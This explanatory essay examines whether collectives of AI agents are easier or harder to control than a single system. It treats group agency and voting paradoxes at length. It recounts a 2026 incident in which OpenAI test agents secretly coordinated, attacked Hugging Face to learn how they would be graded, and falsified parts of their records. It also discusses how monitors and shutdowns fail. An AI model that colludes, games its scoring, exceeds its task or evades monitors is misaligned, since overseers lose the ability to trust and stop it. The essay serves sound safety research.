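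The risk of shared failures depends on how many different models are in use. If a thousand companies all run their agents on one model, a single flaw in it could affect all of them. A government worried about shared failures should count models, while one worried about a takeover should also look at who owns the computers.

### What would decide between the claims

Researchers could measure what Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about by recording how long the second-best developer takes to match each new leading model, and how much the leader has improved by then. If that gap in ability stays constant or shrinks as AI systems do more of the research, growth is spreading as Hanson expected. If it keeps widening, one project may be moving toward a decisive advantage.

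To test whether AI systems would act together against people, researchers could place agents in a simulated company where a few of them begin to steal computing power. Each of the others could join, ignore or report the theft. Some groups would be copies of one model with a single owner, others copies with rival owners, and others models from different makers. If agents from different makers reported the theft and copies did not, that would support running several models side by side. Researchers would need thousands of trials, because even a 0.1 percent chance that an agent reports the theft matters in a large conspiracy. The agents would also have to be unable to tell that they were being tested.

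Critch's story takes years to unfold, so a short simulation can't show whether it would happen. But companies will automate their management at different times, as the German petrol stations did with their prices, so economists could compare how many hours boards spend reviewing decisions before and after their competitors automate. If the hours fall mainly where competition is strongest, and don't recover when something goes wrong, the process Critch described has begun.

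## Whether a collective is easier to control

People control an AI system to the extent that they can see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. Some researchers expect control to be easier with many cooperating systems than with one equally capable system, because a group has to do in the open some of what a single mind does internally. Others expect large groups to be harder to watch and much harder to switch off. For years both sides argued mostly from analogies with companies and markets. Since July 2026 they have also had a real case, the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents.

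### Why many parts might help

Agents in a group have to communicate, and people can read their messages if they are in plain language. A single system's thinking takes place in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may therefore be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate the visible interactions between agents. If copies exchanged internal representations instead, as Patel hopes they will, people couldn't simply read them. The network's advantage also shrinks when a single system writes out its reasoning, as many current models do.

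An owner can divide work and knowledge so that no member can do much harm alone. In a company that pays suppliers, one agent might approve invoices and another send the money, and neither could use the other's tools. A single system that did the whole job would have every permission. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent's access to a registered role and hiding the details of the monitoring system from all the agents.

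Members can also check one another. If three agents review the same invoice and only one approves it, the owner knows which agent to inspect. The owner can then clear that agent's memory or replace it with a different model without changing the others.

If a false alarm halts one agent in a collective of 1,000 for a day, the owner loses about a thousandth as much work as if it had halted a single system doing the same work, provided that the other agents don't depend on the halted one. The owner can therefore reasonably stop an agent on much weaker suspicion.

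Eric Drexler argued that the greatest danger came from systems that pursue open-ended aims in the world, and that the AI services he forecast wouldn't need such aims. A translation service, for example, gains nothing by acquiring more computers or resisting a shutdown. He thought large projects could also do without them. To design a power grid, several services would propose plans, others would look for faults, people would choose a plan, and further services would each carry out part of it. Together the services might plan better than any person, though none would have the whole project as its aim. Drexler also thought developers could prevent the services from colluding by building them differently and limiting what they shared.

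The argument is sound for a service that stays within its task. But the services need a coordinator, and Ngo objects that it would resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. This objection applies to safety as well as performance.

### Why many parts might hurt

A large group can produce more messages than people can read. If 10,000 agents each sent one 20-word message a minute, it would take about 840 people, reading at a normal speed without breaks, to keep up. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents may interact far too often for human overseers to follow, and that a capable system might deliberately overwhelm the people who approve its actions.

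The owner would then need AI systems to read the messages. Copies of the supervised model are the cheapest choice and possibly the worst, because a model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Copies might also cover for one another. When an investigator questions an employee's colleagues, their answers are useful partly because their interests differ from the employee's, but copies may all have the same interests.

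Nobody can switch off a decentralized collective, because nobody owns all of it. If one government ordered the trading agents in its country to stop, agents abroad could take over their business, so each country would have a reason to let others act first. Stopping some of the agents would also achieve little if the rest already had the same information.

One careful owner could get most of the benefits of dividing work among agents, comparing their outputs and shutting some of them down. OpenAI owned every agent in the Hugging Face attack and ran them on its own computers, so control should have been easier there than in a market of agents with thousands of owners.

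### How the agents found one another

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account of the attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public details. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published its own technical report the same week.

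The agents had formed a group once before. According to OpenAI, an agent in training lacked a file on May 12 and left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. An internal team saw them doing this in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic overloaded the service on July 4, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. The incident managers didn't realize that the agents had been communicating or why that was important. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7.

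In the new tests, which measured hacking ability, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones, and that agents with more time to think were more likely to join.

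The group soon had leaders. One agent with a large token budget took over notes from the agent that had started the board and was working on the same task. While it was active, it gave about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources, asked one another to wait, and announced plans so that others could veto them. On July 11 the group turned to Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in all.

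### Why they did it

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their work. The agents believed that an automated judge would read the records of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find clues about the judge at Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using such a judge.

OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions to the tasks. The evidence is consistent with both motives. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found interest in the scoring in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It judged the scoring to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or attempts for about 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

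The agents also tended to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, but the group never found a general way to fool the scoring. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts. Such doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out.

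Training probably encouraged this unauthorized communication. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained the main model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". That model, which OpenAI never intended to release, ran about 95 percent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran most of the others. OpenAI believes that training models to work together through an official tool taught them to look for partners without it. In one training run, OpenAI found that serious unauthorized communication rose sharply as training went on. Training agents to cooperate may therefore make them harder to keep apart.

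### What stopped them

OpenAI's staff didn't stop the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process shut them down. Activity fell, partly because the agents had found little that helped them with the scoring. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16.

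OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 in response to a new security alert that day. On July 20 it linked the attack to its agents and disabled the message boards, 69 days after the first note and about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using a board. On July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on July 29 it found one more version still running.

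The incident gives mixed evidence about whether shutting down part of a group works. The attack lost momentum after its coordinators stopped running, which suggests that removing a few members can disrupt a group. But the agent that started the board had passed its work to a successor, and erasing the earlier board had delayed the agents by only a few days. Agents running on another model later used material that members of the group had left behind. So an owner who stops some agents also has to find whatever they saved for others.

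The incident also counts against a simple version of Drexler's argument. Every agent had a task with a definite end, and most of what the agents did was meant to help with their own or each other's tasks, yet they broke into another company. Drexler could reply that these were general agents on bounded assignments, some with enough tokens to work for days, whereas his services would be limited in their means as well as their goals. The incident doesn't refute that version, but it shows that a narrow assignment isn't enough to make a general agent a bounded service.

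### Reading the messages afterwards

The agents wrote down their plans and reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct most of what had happened. About 63,000 of the items on the board were messages rather than files. If each was about 20 words long, one person could read them all in about 90 hours. If OpenAI had assigned a small team to read the messages, the team could have kept up as the board grew.

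METR found many of the agents' messages difficult to interpret without the agents' reasoning, although other agents seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. The records of that reasoning were far longer than the messages. METR had about 1,300 records, and many were several million tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, a person reading full-time would need about 90 years to read them all.

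METR's team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes a careful person probably wouldn't have, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent description of a malicious change to a Hugging Face project. The first reviewing agent didn't make the deception clear, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no clear lies from the reviewing agents but couldn't rule them out. Nobody gave the same records to a model from another company, so we don't know how much of this leniency came from using the same model as judge and subject.

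The records weren't entirely reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of those it reviewed, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with METR's finding only if the monitors use different records from the ones METR reviewed. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A more careful group of agents might write down much less.

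### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose protecting markets of AI agents with four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set rules that limit harm from the whole group | Circuit breakers that slow or halt agents when, for example, their dealings suddenly multiply |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | A reliable way to stop each agent, along with any work it has delegated to others |
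| Monitoring and oversight | Notice new kinds of failure as they happen | Several independent teams of trained people with the authority to investigate and intervene |
| Regulation | Hold owners responsible from outside the market | Insurance that costs more for riskier agents and excludes those without adequate controls |

They don't expect any single layer to be enough. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same blind spot causes every miss, four layers are no better than one. A market that used one company's model to run its circuit breakers, test its agents and advise its overseers could have little more protection than a single layer provides.

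The paper acknowledges that its proposal has drawbacks. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, which could start a race to the bottom like those Critch described unless buyers pay extra for certified safety. Someone also has to run the market's central directory and enforcement systems, and a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could take control of these and turn them against everyone else. So the more a decentralized collective relies on central safeguards, the more vulnerable it is to an attacker who captures them.

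### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues doubt that developers can make billions of agents safe by correcting each one. They compare the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to earn better ratings, to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment", which relies on rules and on roles that work no matter who fills them. A court can function with different people as judge, lawyer and juror because everyone knows what each role requires and holds the others to it.

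In one proposed scheme, AI systems with different duties would check one another. A labor department's system might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system might test whether another agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. People would hold some of the roles, and no system would regulate itself.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident created something like institutions on their own, with owners, vetoes and recognized coordinators. These mostly helped them cheat more efficiently. The rules restrained them once, when an agent considered emailing an outside researcher for access to data. It asked the other agents for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan. But an institution controls its members only if somebody outside the group can enforce its purpose. Courts also benefit from the different interests of the people in them, and copies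 of one model might not have different interests even with different titles.

### Whether either would have caught the attack

A circuit breaker could have caught the attack early. These agents were supposed to have no contact, so even one message was a warning sign. About two days before the first breach at Hugging Face, they posted more than 1,000. But the breaker would have had to monitor the service they used, which nobody had designed for messages. Operators of the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe must likewise identify every channel before they can guard it.

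OpenAI received warnings, but its staff underestimated them. Independent overseers are therefore the most relevant of the four measures, because an outside team with the power to halt a test might have decided differently on June 27. Better ways to stop agents would have helped with the cleanup. Insurance would have helped only if it covered a developer's internal tests, where the attack happened, but the proposal focuses on markets.

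OpenAI has some evidence that a separate reviewer would have helped, which supports the idea behind institutional alignment. Its products can use a second model to review an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI had not used this reviewer in the tests, but when it ran the reviewer on records of the attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another preliminary experiment, agents with an ordinary product's instructions and software were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI ran the tests and produced these results itself, and it knew what it was looking for.

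OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Staff must now pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when people saw a warning and let the agents continue.

### Comparing a group with a single system

The attack alone doesn't show that groups are harder to control, because nobody ran an equally capable single system under the same conditions. Single agents may break rules too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

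A fair experiment would compare a group with a single system that did equally well on ordinary tasks, perhaps by using a better model or more tokens. Researchers would give both some impossible tasks in a sealed copy of a company's network, with harmless imitations of outside systems to attack. They would record how often each broke the rules, how long monitors took to notice, and how long all activity took to end after an order to stop. Groups would be easier to control if monitors recognized plans sooner from a group's messages than from a single system's reasoning, and if removing a few members reliably ended a forbidden project. They would be harder to control if new members kept resuming the project from others' notes, or if the time needed to stop all activity grew quickly with group size.

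Researchers need to test separately which monitor to use. They could plant known violations in the records and have copies of the agents' model, models from other companies, and people review them. If the copies excused many violations that the other reviewers caught, they would be a developer's weakest form of oversight, despite being the cheapest.

A collective with many owners is hard to imitate in a laboratory, but several companies could hold drills. They could let their agents cooperate on a harmless job, then try to stop it completely without warning their staff. If ten companies took days to stop a job that one company could stop in minutes, that would be direct evidence that decentralized collectives are hard to control.

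Real incidents could supply more evidence if outsiders investigated each one in the same way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish whether copies colluded, whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions, and whether particular training caused the behavior. Comparing incidents that involved one agent with those that involved many would then show whether groups break rules more often for the same amount of work, and whether people take longer to catch them.

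## Whose goals a collective pursues

To find out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents and counted their motives. Counting makes sense if a group pursues whatever most of its members want. But a group can also pursue the goals of whoever directs it, goals that come from how it makes decisions, or no goal at all.

The question of whose goals a system pursues is simpler for a unified superintelligence than for a collective. People may not know what the goals are, but they know which system has them. That system might have internal conflicts, since, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, some philosophers think that even a person's mind consists of smaller agents. But a system that acts as one agent has to settle those conflicts before it acts, whereas the members of a collective can act on opposing goals at the same time.

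Suppose a drug company uses a million copies of a model to look for a malaria treatment. If training made every copy care about curing disease, the collective pursues its members' goal. If each copy cares only about its own task, such as checking one molecule, the collective pursues the company's goal, which no copy shares. If the copies decide by voting, they may adopt a plan that neither the company nor most of the copies would have chosen. If the copies work for rival companies, the collective may have no goal, though it can still do harm that nobody intends.

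### How a group can differ from its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* builds on the book. It says that any agent must have something that works as beliefs about how things are, something that works as goals for how things should be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. List thinks companies, courts and states can meet these conditions even when their members disagree. Cooperation alone isn't enough, so he regards workers on strike as individuals acting together, not as a group agent.

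A voting problem called the discursive dilemma shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a program. They agree to release it if it has been through proper testing and its license is clear, and otherwise to hold it back. They vote as follows:

| Agent | Tested? | License clear? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
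| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent is consistent, but the majority isn't. It accepts both conditions for release and rejects the release.

Courts face the same problem. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes three judges who must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant had been forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two of the three judges therefore favor a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

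The three agents can vote on the conditions and let those results determine the release. The group is then consistent, but it releases a program that two of its three members wanted to hold back. If they vote only on the release, the majority gets its way, but the group can't explain its decision, because for each condition a majority thinks the program meets it. They could also let one agent decide everything, which would be consistent but make the other two irrelevant.

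List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can do all of the following: work for every combination of consistent individual opinions, give all members an equal say, settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Pettit thinks a group has a mind of its own if it stays consistent by following its earlier judgments, even when most members now disagree.

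The problem can get worse as a group grows. Suppose each agent has a 60 percent chance of accepting each condition, independently of the other condition and the other agents. A group of three will contradict itself in this way about 12 percent of the time. Among 1,000 agents, about 600 will accept each condition but only about 360 will accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. If the chance is 80 percent instead, about 640 will accept both and the contradiction disappears. With five conditions it returns, because only about 330 will accept all five.

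Identical copies avoid the dilemma if they all reach the same judgments, because the majority is then as consistent as any single copy. But copies that divide up the work may disagree because they see different evidence. One may read the test results while another reads the license. Even copies with the same evidence may disagree when the model is unsure, because random sampling can lead them to different judgments. If 60 percent of 1,000 copies accepted each condition for this reason, the group would contradict itself just as 1,000 different agents would.

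A collective of copies can often avoid this problem by sharing evidence instead of votes. If B doubts the license because of one file, A and C can read the file and may change their minds. This works less well in a decentralized collective, whose members may hide evidence from one another or want different things.

### A test for collective agency

Jørgensen and colleagues developed a mathematical test for whether a group acts as one agent. They start with a detailed causal model of the group, in which each decision and each outcome has a mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind a member's decision is the member's policy, the rule by which it chooses. Researchers can intervene on any mechanism, for example by changing the reward for an action, and work out how the members' policies adjust.

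In the simplest version, a decision-maker is an agent with the goal U if its policy s is always a best response:

for every setting c of the other mechanisms, s gives the highest possible expected value of U

U is a function that assigns a number to each outcome. A stone counts as an agent under this definition, because if U assigns the same number to every outcome, the stone can't do badly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if changes in the other mechanisms sometimes change how it acts on the information it has.

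Researchers then build a simpler model that merges the members' decisions into one. The simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that they can translate between the two,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V\* for those of the simple one. τ translates outcomes into the simple model, and ω translates interventions. On the left, researchers intervene in the detailed model and then simplify the result, while on the right they simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model. If both sides always give the same probabilities, and the merged decision in the simple model meets the definition of an agent, the group acts as a collective agent.

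The actor and critic from machine learning pass this test, though neither aims at the reward itself. Suppose one action earns a reward 30 percent of the time and another 70 percent. The critic learns to predict these rates, and the actor chooses the action with the higher predicted rate. If researchers swap the rates, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to the other action. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices.

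Two agents with the same goal can fail the test. In another of the paper's examples, each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each gets two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and none if they choose differently. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can stay at one point each indefinitely. The simple model predicts only the first outcome, but the pair can settle on either, so it isn't a collective agent.

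If each agent instead chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes. Copies may have an advantage here if each expects the other to choose as it does.

Jørgensen and colleagues tested larger groups by simulating five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who decided how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

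| How each country decided | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| It chose the level with the greatest total benefit, using payments that made honest voting worthwhile | 95.0% lower |
| It chose the median citizen's preferred level | 88.6% lower |
| It let one citizen, drawn at random, decide | 9.3% higher |

The mathematics guaranteed that the first method could work, because the citizens' preferences add up to a single preference of the same form. The median vote had no such guarantee, so its result is more informative. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so differences in how much a country behaved like an agent came only from the decision rule. The failure with random dictators is weaker evidence, because a different model of the country might have predicted better.

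The test has several limits. It requires researchers to intervene, so a record of what a group has done may not be enough. The answer depends on the standard of rationality used, as in the example of two agents with a shared goal. Different goals can explain the same behavior, so a group can pass the test even if researchers can't tell exactly which goal it has. The method describes policies that have settled, not agents that are still learning, and doesn't specify how accurate an approximate prediction must be. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language models only as a future application.

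The paper suggests that the test could help rule out dangerous goals. Some developers hope to check AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a judge, which works only if the debaters don't secretly cooperate. The paper proves that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes in the other mechanisms, provided that the simple model keeps all the information the members use. This condition is hard to apply to language models because their parameters stay fixed while they work, but their behavior adapts to what they read. Whether they meet it may depend on what a researcher counts as part of the policy.

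### What copies have in common

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thought digital minds could have well-aligned goals because they could be duplicates of one another. Every copy does start with whatever lasting preferences training produced, whether that is honesty or a hidden wish for power, regardless of what its owners tell it to do. Duplication therefore helps copies conspire as much as it helps them work together for a company.

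A copy's instructions also affect what it pursues. A supplier and its customer might use the same model to negotiate a price, with one copy told to raise it and the other to lower it. Both copies may deeply prefer to serve whoever instructs them, and that shared preference puts them on opposite sides. Roles can also set copies against each other inside one company, if one has to finish a product on time and another has to find reasons to delay it.

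Copying is even less help with goals that refer to whoever holds them. If two copies with different tasks each want "my task" to succeed, they want different things. A goal such as "finish the company's project" refers to the same thing for every copy, so copying it does produce agreement.

Suppose that helping another copy lowers the score on the helper's own task by 1 point and raises the score on the other copy's task by 3. A copy that wants the highest total score helps, because the total rises by 2. A copy that cares only about its own task does better by refusing, unless it expects the other copy to choose as it does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. That exception applies only when both copies are in the same position. If the copy has spare computer time, it has no such reason to give it to one that has nothing to offer in return.

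Training could encourage agents to pursue their own tasks or shared goals, depending on whether the developer rewards each agent for its own score or the group for its joint result. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, so they either cared about more than their own scores or expected help in return.

Copies' values can also diverge as they gather different memories. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered this problem for emulations, software that reproduces a particular human brain. He imagined "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Each copy would agree to be deleted after a short time, before its values could change, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace it. The operators could test that state thoroughly and then make any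 number of copies with known motives.

Shulman expected competition to favor such groups. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each job and delete the copy afterwards. This might make it several times as productive on jobs of less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this arrangement, but a superorganism would accept it and could use the extra income to outbid them for computers.

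Operators of language models can start fresh copies from the same parameters at any time, but doing so erases what the old copies had learned. Shulman suggested saving a new state once a copy had learned what a job required. Operators would then have to test the new state too, because the learning might have changed the copy's goals.

*Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply published on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argues that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks, and that the copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each task than a specialist. An owner who wants specialists may therefore have to let the copies diverge, with less assurance that they still share goals. The reply also argues that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, so making emulations more loyal would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental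 agility. This objection is weaker for AI systems, which evolution didn't design.

Fully shared goals would also remove a restraint on violence. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in return. People who cared about their own lives would face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism could replace the copies it lost. But he thought rival superorganisms could also make treaties that hold. Copies from each side would form joint inspection teams, and regular resets would keep them from carrying home secrets.

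### Whether group goals are only a manner of speaking

List argues that groups can have goals, against the skeptical view that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is only shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. He says that social scientists can't explain some groups without treating them as agents. Economists predict what firms will do by assuming that they maximize profit, and scholars of the Cold War modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behavior, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property, just as we do with gravity.

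He relies partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that if we can usefully predict something's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it, then it really has them. Jørgensen and colleagues' test is a stricter version of this idea, since the predictions must also hold when something changes.

Strategic voting is a problem for List's argument. Suppose A, B and C vote on the two conditions, and B wants to stop the release. If B votes honestly, the program is released. If B falsely votes that the testing was inadequate, that condition fails by two votes to one and the program is not released. Anyone who treated the group as an agent would conclude that it believed the testing was inadequate, although two of its three members believed the opposite and only B's own goal explains the vote.

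Describing a group as a whole explains its lasting behavior better than describing its individual members. A court can follow a precedent long after the judges who set it have retired, even if the present judges might never have chosen it themselves. The court's rules, records and roles explain this better than any one judge's goals. An overseer of AI agents could test for the same persistence by replacing the members one at a time. If the group kept pursuing the same end with entirely new members, the overseer would have to treat that end as the group's, whether or not the group had goals in the full sense that a person does.

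### What to correct when a collective goes wrong

Aligning each member doesn't determine what the group does. A, B and C were all honest and all wanted to release only sound software, yet if they voted on each condition, they would release a program that two of them opposed. Agents that share a goal can get stuck on a poor outcome, and agents that serve their owners well can fight because their owners are rivals. Alignment still helps, because a group can't easily commit fraud if each member needed to carry it out would recognize it and refuse. But if the group divides the work finely enough, the members may all be unable to recognize the fraud.

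Suppose the program is released and its license turns out to be invalid. Only A favored the release, but the mistake depended on both A and C. Both voted that the license was clear, and the release would have failed if either had voted otherwise. Correcting either agent would prevent this mistake but not the next one, in which different agents might form the majorities. To rule out releases that most members oppose, the owner has to change the voting rule, and the group may then be unable to give consistent reasons for what it does.

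The right way to correct a collective's goal generally depends on where the goal comes from. An owner can investigate this by changing one part of the collective at a time.

| Source of the goal | What an experiment would show | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The members | The behavior continues under new instructions but stops when a different model replaces the copies | The model, and so every copy of it |
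| The director or owner | The behavior changes when the instructions change | The instructions, or whoever gives them |
| The group's own organization | The behavior survives new members and a new director but changes with the decision rule | The rules, roles and shared records |
| No goal | No single goal predicts how the behavior responds to changes | The incentives of the separate owners |

These sources can combine, so one experiment may not be enough. Owners of decentralized collectives also can't run most of these experiments, because each controls only some of the members.

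Courts may have to assign blame for harm before anyone has found its source. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organized groups can be responsible for what they do, over and above their members. Holding such groups responsible could close some "responsibility gaps", in which a group causes harm but no individual is enough at fault to answer for all of it. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

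Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that liability agreements could close the gaps only by applying existing principles of group responsibility, so AI would need no special rules.

A liability agreement would add little if one company ran A, B and C, because that company would be the obvious one to sue over the license. The agreement would matter much more if three companies had each supplied an agent, because the owners of B and C could truthfully say that their agents had opposed the release, and A's owner could say that one vote out of three can't release anything.
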